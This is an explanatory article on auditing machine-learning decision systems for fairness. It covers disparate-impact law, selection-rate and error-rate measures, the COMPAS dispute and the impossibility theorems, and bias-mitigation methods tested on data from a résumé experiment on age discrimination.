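# Auditing AI systems for fairness in controlled tests, and reducing bias in deployed models

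## Disparate impact, fairness measures and kinds of audit

Employers, lenders, welfare offices and police forces use software to score, rank or sort people when deciding whom to interview, what interest to charge or whom to investigate. Much of this software consists of machine-learning models, which derive their rules from records of past cases instead of from a programmer's instructions. Such a model can produce different results for men and women, or for Black and white applicants, even when its inputs include neither sex nor race. Postcodes, schools and gaps in employment can correlate with either, and if past decisions favoured one group, the model learns that pattern.

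A fairness audit measures these differences between protected groups, people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex or age. Mitigation is any change to a system's data, training, scores or use that aims to reduce a measured difference. Researchers usually try a mitigation in a testbed, a fixed setting such as a dataset, a simulation or a set of test cases, where they can run a system repeatedly while holding other factors constant. They can't hold those factors constant in deployment, where new people apply, staff overrule the software and the population changes, so a correction that closes a gap in the testbed may not close it in use.

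### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent. An employer who rejects an applicant because of her race or sex commits disparate treatment. Disparate impact arises when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court read disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified Black workers at a higher rate than white workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991.

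A disparate-impact claim has three steps, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The claimant must first show that a particular practice, such as using a résumé-scoring model, causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available practice that has less disparate impact and serves its legitimate needs. Lawyers call such a practice a less discriminatory alternative, and some lenders now use software to search for one.

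Officials disagree about how demanding each step should be. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these guidelines (EEOC, 1978), a selection procedure with an adverse impact generally counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it, for instance with a study showing that scores predict job performance. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with the smaller adverse impact. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) applied existing Title VII requirements to selection tools that use AI.

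The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected this approach on 9 June 2026 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. It reasoned that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race, which is itself discrimination, and that the government may not push them to do so. Its example was *Ricci*, in which New Haven had to choose between promoting firefighters based on an exam on which white candidates had done best and discarding the results because of that disparity. The Office would therefore limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. On its reading, an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the claimant's alternative must be equally effective, taking cost into account.

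Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defended the older reading in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argued that asking whether a screen measures what the job requires works as well for software as it did for paper exams, and that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. The disagreement matters for a model trained on past hiring decisions, which can produce a disparity that nobody intended and may predict former managers' preferences better than it predicts good work. Under the Guidelines, the employer would need evidence of validity, whereas under the 2026 opinion a plausible connection with the job would probably be enough.

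As of December 2026, the doctrine survives in statute and precedent, but federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing it. The Justice Department presented the June opinion as a means of implementing Executive Order 14281, which rejected much of disparate-impact liability. The opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private or state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026), and a later administration can overrule it. The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive part of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the proposal is under White House review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its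 Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules, effective 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Mortgage lenders still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act (LexBlog, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also renounced disparate-impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). States keep their own laws, including Illinois's HB 3773, which specifically targets discrimination through AI in employment. The EU prohibits "indirect discrimination", notably in Directives 2000/43/EC and 2000/78/EC. Under EU law, a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

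### Selection rates, the four-fifths rule and statistical significance

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a given decision, such as a recommendation for interview. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

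Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The rates are 0.60 and 0.42, and the women's impact ratio is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70, which falls short of four-fifths. The ratio alone does not show whether luck could have produced the gap. For that, auditors commonly use the pooled two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference between the two rates by the variation to expect if both groups had the same underlying chance of selection:

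z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. In the example, p is 102/200 = 0.51, the denominator is about 0.071, and z is 0.18/0.071, or about 2.5. By convention, a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a value that far from zero less than 5 percent of the time.

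If the employer instead selects 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the impact ratio is lower, at 0.67, but z is only 0.89. Differences at least this large would be common if the two groups had equal chances, and moving a single place from a man to a woman would bring the ratio to exactly 1. The z-test is only a rough approximation with so few people, but Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, leads to the same conclusion. With large numbers, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If an employer selects 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,700 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.95, but z is above 4.

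Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A smaller gap may still amount to adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Some courts rely on the four-fifths rule and others on significance tests, and the two can give opposite results. The clearest case of adverse impact is a ratio below 0.8 with a statistically significant difference, because it meets both tests.

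Machine-learning researchers have often treated the four-fifths rule as if it were the law. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) criticised this habit, noting that the EEOC itself had called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". The habit does the most harm when an audit splits people into small intersectional groups, such as older Black women. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) found that fixed cut-offs often flag noise in such groups while missing real disparities in larger ones. Ferrara proposes using a conventional significance test for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones, and reporting the smallest disparity that an audit could detect in a group of a given size. An audit that finds no disparity is little evidence against disparities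 smaller than that.

### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates take no account of whether the decisions were right. When the true outcome is known, a confusion matrix sets it against the system's decision. Imagine a model that flags welfare claims for fraud, and 1,000 claimants from one group:

| | Fraud | No fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 700 | 750 |
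| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome, is 200/1,000, or 20 percent. The false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome who are flagged, is 100/800, or 12.5 percent. The false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome who are missed, is 50/200, or 25 percent. The false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who do not have the outcome, is 100/250, or 40 percent.

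The false positive rate and the false discovery rate both count the same 100 people but divide by different totals. An honest claimant would use the false positive rate to judge how likely the system is to flag her, while an investigator opening a flagged file would use the false discovery rate to judge how likely the flag is to be wrong. Two groups can match on one rate and differ widely on the other.

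A fairness measure compares one or more of these quantities across groups. Equal selection rates, or statistical parity, requires the system to flag the same share of each group, even if their base rates differ. Equalized odds requires the groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same probability of the outcome in every group. For example, if 30 percent of the men who score 0.3 have committed fraud, then 30 percent of the women who score 0.3 must have too. The system flags people who score above a threshold, so moving the threshold changes the error rates but not calibration. When base rates differ, no imperfect system can satisfy both calibration and equalized odds, a result made famous by the dispute over the COMPAS risk score.

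Each measure also has a limitation. Ferrara points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel and the selection rates are equal. Calculating error rates requires knowing the correct outcomes, which are often unknown because of the decision itself. For example, an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Hiring audits mostly rely on selection rates for this reason.

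### Kinds of audit

According to the textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice*, no single test can determine whether a system is fair. A sound test can show that discrimination exists, but passing it does not prove that the system is fair. The strength of the evidence depends largely on which factors the auditor was able to hold constant.

An audit costs least when it uses records of decisions an organisation has already made. These outcome records show what happened to real people, but not under controlled conditions. The groups may differ in qualifications, or a recruiting drive may have brought in an unusual pool of applicants. An analyst can adjust statistically for factors such as experience or education, but this can hide part of the problem, because a factor such as previous salary may itself reflect earlier discrimination. The records also omit people who never applied.

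A correspondence experiment uses fictitious applicants who differ only in the trait being tested. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were identical except for a white-sounding or a Black-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50 percent more likely to get a callback, an advantage equivalent to eight additional years of experience. The design isolates the employer's reaction to the name, although a name may also suggest social class. Because the paired résumés shared details such as neighbourhood, the experiment could not detect discrimination based on those details, such as an employer avoiding applicants from mostly Black districts. It therefore probably understates the disadvantage that real applicants face. It also measured callbacks, not job offers.

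Some researchers send testers in person instead of sending written materials. Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman trained 38 testers of similar age and education to dress similarly and bargain from a script at about 150 car dealerships. They found that Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. They did not try to equalise the testers' accents. Researchers cannot use statistics to decide whether an accent is a confounding factor or part of what race means in practice, because that is a social question.

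Software allows a more tightly controlled test, because an auditor can run a system on a fixed dataset with known outcomes, compute each group's error rates, apply a correction and run the same cases again. Since the cases are the same, they cannot explain a change in the gap between groups' error rates. Most before-and-after comparisons in the research literature take this form. However, the results may not hold in deployment, because the people a system is used on almost never come from the same population as its training data, and staff rarely follow its output mechanically.

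With access to the deployed model, an auditor can re-run it on the people it scored, or on copies of their files with one detail altered. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argued that this makes disparate-impact law easier to enforce against algorithms than against human managers. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court found no common practice in the separate judgements of thousands of managers, whereas a federal court in *Mobley v. Workday* described the company's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy" that covered all the applicants in a proposed nationwide group. Kim and Eisler overstate the point when they call an algorithm always consistent, because vendors update their models and language models produce varying answers. They are right, though, that patterns across many runs can remain stable. They consider access the larger obstacle, because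 "plaintiffs cannot challenge what they cannot see". A re-run also reproduces only the scores, not what recruiters did with them.

A live trial uses the system, or its corrected version, on real cases. The strongest design randomly assigns cases to the old procedure or the new one, which balances the two groups. A live trial also shows how staff respond to the software, which no stored dataset can. But a trial is slow and often small, it covers one place and period, and its errors affect real people.

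### Auditing without race data

All these comparisons require knowing each person's group, unless the auditor invents the applicants, and often nobody has recorded that information. US rules generally bar lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, and job applicants may decline to answer. Chien and colleagues analysed 15 US legal actions over algorithms and counted missing group information among five gaps that researchers should help to close. Another source of data may soon disappear. Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* describes an EEOC vote to publish a proposal that would end employers' duty to report the demographics of their workforces.

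Auditors who lack data on race can run a voluntary survey or match names to records that include it, and if neither works, they can infer it. The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with census tables showing the racial make-up of people with each common surname. It multiplies each group's share by the fraction of that group's national population living in the person's neighbourhood, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, people with a given surname might be 70 percent white, 25 percent Black and 5 percent from other groups, and the neighbourhood might house four times as large a fraction of the country's Black population as of any other group. Weighting the Black share by 4 and the others by 1 gives 0.70 for white, 1.00 for Black and 0.05 for other groups. Dividing each by their sum gives a probability of about 57 percent that the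 person is Black and 40 percent that the person is white.

The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within a racial group. It works less well for Black Americans than for Hispanic or Asian Americans, because many Black Americans share surnames with white Americans. Marriage and adoption also cause errors. The method provides no information about sex, age or disability.

Errors in individual guesses can distort the measured gap if they don't average out. An auditor who counts only people with a probability above, say, 80 percent drops most residents of mixed neighbourhoods, whose incomes and credit histories may differ from those of the people who remain. Using the probabilities as weights keeps these residents in the sample but misses discrimination between people with similar names and addresses. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 50 percent probability of being Black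 and a 50 percent probability of being white. In fact, 50 are Black and 50 are white, and the employer selects 20 of the Black applicants and 30 of the white applicants. The weighted method assigns half of the 50 selections to each group, giving both a selection rate of 50 percent when the true rates are 40 percent for Black applicants and 60 percent for white applicants.

### Where a correction can act

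Developers can correct a measured gap between groups by changing the data, the training or the decisions. They can change the data by collecting more cases from a neglected group, or by reweighing, which gives training examples different weights so that group and outcome are no longer associated. In training, they can add a penalty for group differences to the objective, alongside the penalty for inaccurate predictions. They can also leave the model unchanged and adjust how its scores are turned into decisions, for example by setting a different threshold for each group.

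That last option is often the simplest to apply and the hardest to defend in law, because it explicitly treats people differently by group. Since 1991 Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. A better ratio can also leave no one better off. The employer who selected 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women could raise the impact ratio from 0.70 to 1 by selecting 18 fewer men and no additional women, which is known as levelling down.

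## The COMPAS risk score and why fairness measures conflict

Judges, probation officers and parole officers in the United States use software to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. One of the best-known products is Northpointe's COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which uses answers to a questionnaire to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016, a group of journalists and Northpointe each examined the same records from Broward County, Florida, and reached opposite conclusions about whether the score was biased against Black defendants.

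### ProPublica's audit and Northpointe's reply

The journalists worked for ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) explains their method. Through a public records request, they obtained scores for all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 pretrial assessments, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

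COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending. Its counts give these results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of medium and high scorers who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

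Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who reoffended, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. The gap between the rates was smaller in percentage points, but the ratio was larger.

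Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias. The company compared people with the same rating instead of people with the same outcome. The last row of the table shows that people with a medium or high score were about equally likely to reoffend in either group. COMPAS also ranked people about equally well within each group. In ProPublica's own analysis, the higher-scoring person was the one who reoffended in 62.5 percent of comparable pairs of white defendants and 62.3 percent of comparable pairs of Black defendants.

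*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica's two-year files contained too many reoffenders, because ProPublica applied its two-year cut-off only to people who had not reoffended. This error inflates the base rates of reoffending and the share of flagged people who reoffended. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which ProPublica calculated separately among people who did not reoffend and people who did, so the disparity at the centre of the audit remains.

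### Why both sides could be right

The two sides' figures are arithmetically related. In a group of n people with base rate p, pn people reoffend and (1 − p)n do not. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, or one minus the false negative rate. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, or one minus the false discovery rate.

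The tool correctly flags TPR × pn people. They make up a share PPV of everyone it flags, so the total number of flags is TPR × pn / PPV. The remaining share, 1 − PPV, consists of people who do not reoffend, which makes TPR × pn × (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p)n people who do not reoffend gives:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and a TPR of 0.7 in two groups, with base rates of 50 and 20 percent. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × (0.3/0.7) × 0.7 = 0.30 in the first group and 0.25 × (0.3/0.7) × 0.7 = 0.075 in the second, even though the tool finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags are equally reliable.

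In a group of 1,000 people with the lower base rate, the tool flags 140 of the 200 reoffenders and 60 of the other 800. Matching the first group's false positive rate of 30 percent would mean flagging 240 of those 800. Only 140 of the 380 flags would then be correct, and the PPV would drop from 70 to 37 percent.

The Broward figures fit the same formula. The ratio p/(1 − p) is about 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, which by itself would make the Black false positive rate 1.6 times the white rate. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, which widens the gap, while its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants narrows it. Together, these produce the 1.9-fold difference that ProPublica found.

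### The impossibility results

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to prove that if a tool has the same PPV in two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. The exception is a tool that makes no false positives, whether it predicts perfectly or misses some reoffenders.

Moving a common threshold up or down does not close the gap in false positive rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) worked through an example of a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent, and the gap remained at every threshold.

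Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no flags. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a score equals the share of people with that score who have the outcome.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
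- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

Calibration and the two balance conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. To see why, let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members without the outcome, and y the average score of those with it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to a judge's estimates.

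Removing information about race from the inputs does not resolve the conflict between fairness measures. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) showed that when base rates differ between groups, removing all group information from a model's inputs, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that helps to predict the outcome.

### What the results leave open

The theorems rule out exact equality on every measure, but they don't fix the size of the gaps. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived a formula for the total. It applies to a model whose scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. A weighted sum of the model's miscalibration between groups and its imbalances in average score equals:

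mean squared error × (the group's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it)

For two groups of equal size with base rates of 50 and 20 percent, the first group makes up 71 percent of reoffenders and 38 percent of everyone else, a difference of about 0.33. A model with a mean squared error of 0.20 therefore has a total of 0.066. Halving the error halves the total to 0.033, so a more accurate model can reduce several gaps at once. But gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the total, so a smaller total does not guarantee that each gap has shrunk. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments, many fairness corrections mostly reduced one kind of gap while increasing another, and those that made predictions less accurate tended to increase the total.

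Small gaps on several measures may also be acceptable. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that are arithmetically possible when each can differ between groups by a few percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many such combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points. This is consistent with the work of Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved that as the tolerance approaches zero, the data must approach either equal base rates or perfect prediction.

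For Broward's base rates, the formula would allow PPVs of 64 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants, true positive rates of 50 and 55 percent, and false positive rates of about 30 and 25 percent. It does not show whether anyone could build a score with those results. Bell and colleagues searched five real datasets for selections of people that met their limits, but their solver had the actual outcomes, which a deployed model does not. It still sometimes failed, as with a Ukrainian-language exam on which 4 percent of female and 11 percent of male students had the predicted outcome. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) offer more practical evidence in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. They adjusted the outputs of existing models and reduced gaps in selection rates, error rates and predictive value together, with little loss of performance.

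A court could also keep a calibrated score and equalise error rates by using a different decision threshold for each group, making some decisions at random if necessary. The positive predictive values (PPVs) of the decisions would then differ between groups. US constitutional law also treats government decisions that explicitly depend on race as presumptively suspect.

Another proposal is to change the base rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, assume that people respond to penalties and rewards. In their model, an institution first equalises error rates, then adjusts the consequences of a flag for each group until both groups offend or comply at the same rate. Error rates and PPVs can then match, but the same decision may bring a larger fine or longer sentence for one group. That would be hard to defend in a criminal court, and the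 method depends on people responding as the model predicts.

### Which measure should count

The case for ProPublica's measure rests on the harm that false positives do to defendants. Chouldechova calculated that harm under a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between groups is the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. If penalties range from 0 to 12 months, ProPublica's rates imply that Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who do not. Criminal history does not explain all of the disparity. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.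 They were still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge.

The argument for Northpointe's measure is based on how judges use the score. If a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one racial group than for another, a judge would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) objects to judging a tool by its error rates at all, because those rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group. Suppose everyone has either a 60 percent or a 20 percent chance of reoffending, the score correctly identifies which, and a court detains everyone with a 60 percent chance. Group A has 750 higher-risk people out of 1,000, and group B has 250 out of 1,000. The court detains 300 of the 500 people in group A who would not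 reoffend, a false positive rate of 60 percent. In group B it detains 100 of 700, or 14 percent. The rates differ even though the court applied the same standard to everyone, using accurate estimates. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Error rates average over people far from the threshold, whereas a double standard would show in the treatment of people close to it.

Equalising false positive rates can harm both groups. In the Broward data, police rearrested 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel supposed that the best policy was to detain anyone with at least a 25 percent risk of a violent offence. To equalise the rates, a court would have to lower that threshold to 17 percent for white defendants and raise it to 31 percent for Black defendants. (The paper prints these two thresholds the wrong way round,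 as its own discussion shows.) The court would then detain some lower-risk white defendants and release some higher-risk Black defendants, often into communities that any new violence would harm.

A less accurate score can also close the gap in false positive rates. When Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the risk estimates for Black defendants less accurate, the rates became equal only once those estimates were barely better than guessing. Auditors who checked only false positive rates would have recorded this as an improvement.

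They also point out that calibration has weaknesses. A bank could score applicants only by postcode, ignoring their income and credit history, and deny loans to creditworthy people in poorer, mostly Black districts. The score would still be calibrated by race if Black and white residents of each postcode defaulted at the same rate. COMPAS was not calibrated by sex in Broward, where women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Using the same threshold for both sexes would therefore have held women to a stricter standard.

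Unequal false positive rates do not prove a double standard, because groups can differ in their risk distributions, but the extra penalties remain. Elzayn and Goldin defend balance between groups by arguing that people who are alike in the outcome being predicted should receive similar treatment, whatever their group. The choice between that principle and a common risk threshold cannot be made by arithmetic, and Amsterdam later faced such a choice with a welfare-fraud model.

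*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) tested for bias without comparing error rates. It used three causal methods and estimated that Black people received COMPAS scores 12 to 19 percent higher than otherwise similar people, after accounting for factors such as criminal history, socioeconomic status and location. This is evidence that Northpointe's reply is not a complete defence, but the estimate depends on the records including every other relevant difference between the people compared.

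### Arrests as a measure of offending

All these calculations treat a new arrest as a new offence, although many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates will differ even when both groups reoffend at the same rate. Suppose 40 percent of each group reoffends, but police arrest three-quarters of the Black reoffenders and half of the white ones. The recorded base rates would be 30 and 20 percent. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would satisfy every condition in the impossibility theorems, yet it would flag Black reoffenders more often than white ones. A health-risk score that predicted healthcare costs instead of illness had a similar fault.

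Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrests for minor crimes, such as drug use, are a biased measure. They recommend predicting arrests for violent offences instead, which researchers believe are less susceptible to this bias. When they did this for Broward, the racial difference remained. But police clear fewer than half of violent crimes, so these records cannot show how much of the difference comes from offending rather than from who was caught.

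## Testing correction methods on data from a résumé experiment

Hiring records are often a worse measure of merit than arrest records are of crime, because they contain only earlier decisions. A hiring model learns from labels, which record whether a recruiter called each past applicant back. If recruiters passed over older people because of their age, some labels are "no" where an unprejudiced recruiter would have said "yes". Researchers call this label bias. It distorts the model. It also distorts the test, because developers usually measure a model's errors against labels from the same records, so a model that copies the recruiters' prejudice looks accurate. As *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) pointed out, papers on fairness often acknowledge that labels may be biased, but few measure the bias.

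*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how far biased labels can mislead an auditor. Recruiters have rejected 100 younger and 100 older applicants, and a model would call back 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones. Measured against the recruiters' decisions, the model's false positive rates are 30 and 20 percent, a gap of 10 points. (A false positive here is a callback, so it helps the person, unlike in COMPAS.) But the recruiters also called back another 20 younger applicants only because they were young, and rejected 20 of the 100 older applicants only because of their age. Correcting the labels counts the 20 younger applicants as rejections and the 20 older ones as callbacks. If the model would call back 15 people from each of these sets of 20, its corrected false positive rates are 45/120, or 37.5 percent, for younger applicants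 and 5/80, or 6.25 percent, for older ones. The gap has tripled to 31 points, although the model's decisions are the same.

### Reweighing and resampling

Reweighing gives each training example the weight:

w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The top of the fraction is the share of examples that would have this combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that actually has it. For the employer who selected 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, half the applicants are men and 51 percent of all applicants were selected. Selected men make up 30 percent of the data, so each selected man gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.51 / 0.30 = 0.85.

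| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 60 | 0.850 | 51 |
| Men rejected | 40 | 1.225 | 49 |
| Women selected | 42 | 1.214 | 51 |
| Women rejected | 58 | 0.845 | 49 |

The training algorithm multiplies its penalty for each mistake by the weight, so it penalizes a mistake about a selected woman more than a mistake about a selected man. In the weighted data, both groups have a selection rate of 51 percent. The model's decisions can still differ between groups, because other details on a résumé may correlate with sex. Amsterdam later tried reweighing in a live trial of a welfare-fraud model.

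Resampling has a similar effect but deletes or duplicates examples instead of weighting them. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found resampling in 20.7 percent of the projects it examined on the code-sharing site GitHub, more than any other correction to the data.

Neither method changes any labels. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) proposed a different set of weights to correct for biased labels. They assume that each recorded label is a distorted version of an unknown correct one, and prove that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the correct labels. The result holds only if the bias arose in the way they assume.

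### Training under a fairness constraint

A developer can also change what the training algorithm tries to achieve. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. Constrained training looks for the smallest error among models whose gap between groups stays below a chosen limit. A common way to approximate this is to minimise:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer sets λ, the weight on unfairness, and the algorithm picks the model with the lowest total of error rate plus λ times the gap in selection rates. Suppose one model has an 18 percent error rate and a 15-point gap, while another has a 20 percent error rate and a 5-point gap. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.195 and 0.205, so the algorithm picks the first model. With λ at 0.5, they are 0.255 and 0.225, so it picks the second.

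The exponentiated gradient method, which appears in many comparisons, enforces the limit through repeated reweighing. It trains an ordinary model, measures the gap, adjusts the weights to penalize decisions that widen the gap, and trains again. After many rounds, it picks one of the trained models at random to make each decision. Unlike simple reweighing, which uses only the make-up of the data, it also responds to what the model does. Training takes a long time and requires access to the training process, which the buyer of a finished product rarely has.

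### A threshold for each group

The third family of methods does not change the model. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to choose a separate threshold for each group with the least loss of accuracy or profit. The method starts by calculating each group's true positive and false positive rates at every possible threshold.

A simpler goal, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in every group. The method picks a target rate, such as 70 percent, finds the threshold that produces it in each group, and adds up the losses from the resulting mistakes. It then repeats this for other targets and keeps the one with the smallest total loss.

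Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and often no pair of thresholds achieves both. Hardt and colleagues solve this by making some decisions at random. If one threshold gives a group true and false positive rates of 50 and 10 percent, and a lower one gives 80 and 30 percent, applying each to a random half of the group gives 65 and 20 percent. Randomizing can equalize the rates across groups, but only at a level of accuracy that the score can reach in every group, so the group it predicts worst limits the accuracy for all of them.

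They illustrated the costs with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming that a lender profits from borrowers with at least an 82 percent chance of not defaulting. A single threshold for all races kept 99.3 percent of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity kept 92.8 percent, equalized odds 80.2 percent and equal selection rates 69.8 percent. These figures overstate the costs to a real lender, because the calculation counted default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than default on a new loan.

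Setting a separate threshold for each group requires only scores, group membership and past outcomes. But applying the thresholds requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made, and US employers are not allowed to use different cut-offs by race or sex. Hardt and colleagues also warned that the recorded outcomes may be biased. If recruiters wrongly rejected qualified older people, equalising true positive rates does not help them, because they are recorded as unqualified.

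### Hiring models trained on the age experiment

To find out how much this matters, a researcher needs hiring records with a known amount of discrimination. Sariola and colleagues took theirs from a correspondence experiment published in 2019 by the economists David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button, who is also a co-author of the newer study. The economists sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 US cities. The applicants were aged 29 to 31, 49 to 51 or 64 to 66, and the résumés sent to each employer showed comparable skills and experience. Compared with the youngest group, callback rates were 18 percent lower for the middle group and 35 percent lower for the oldest.

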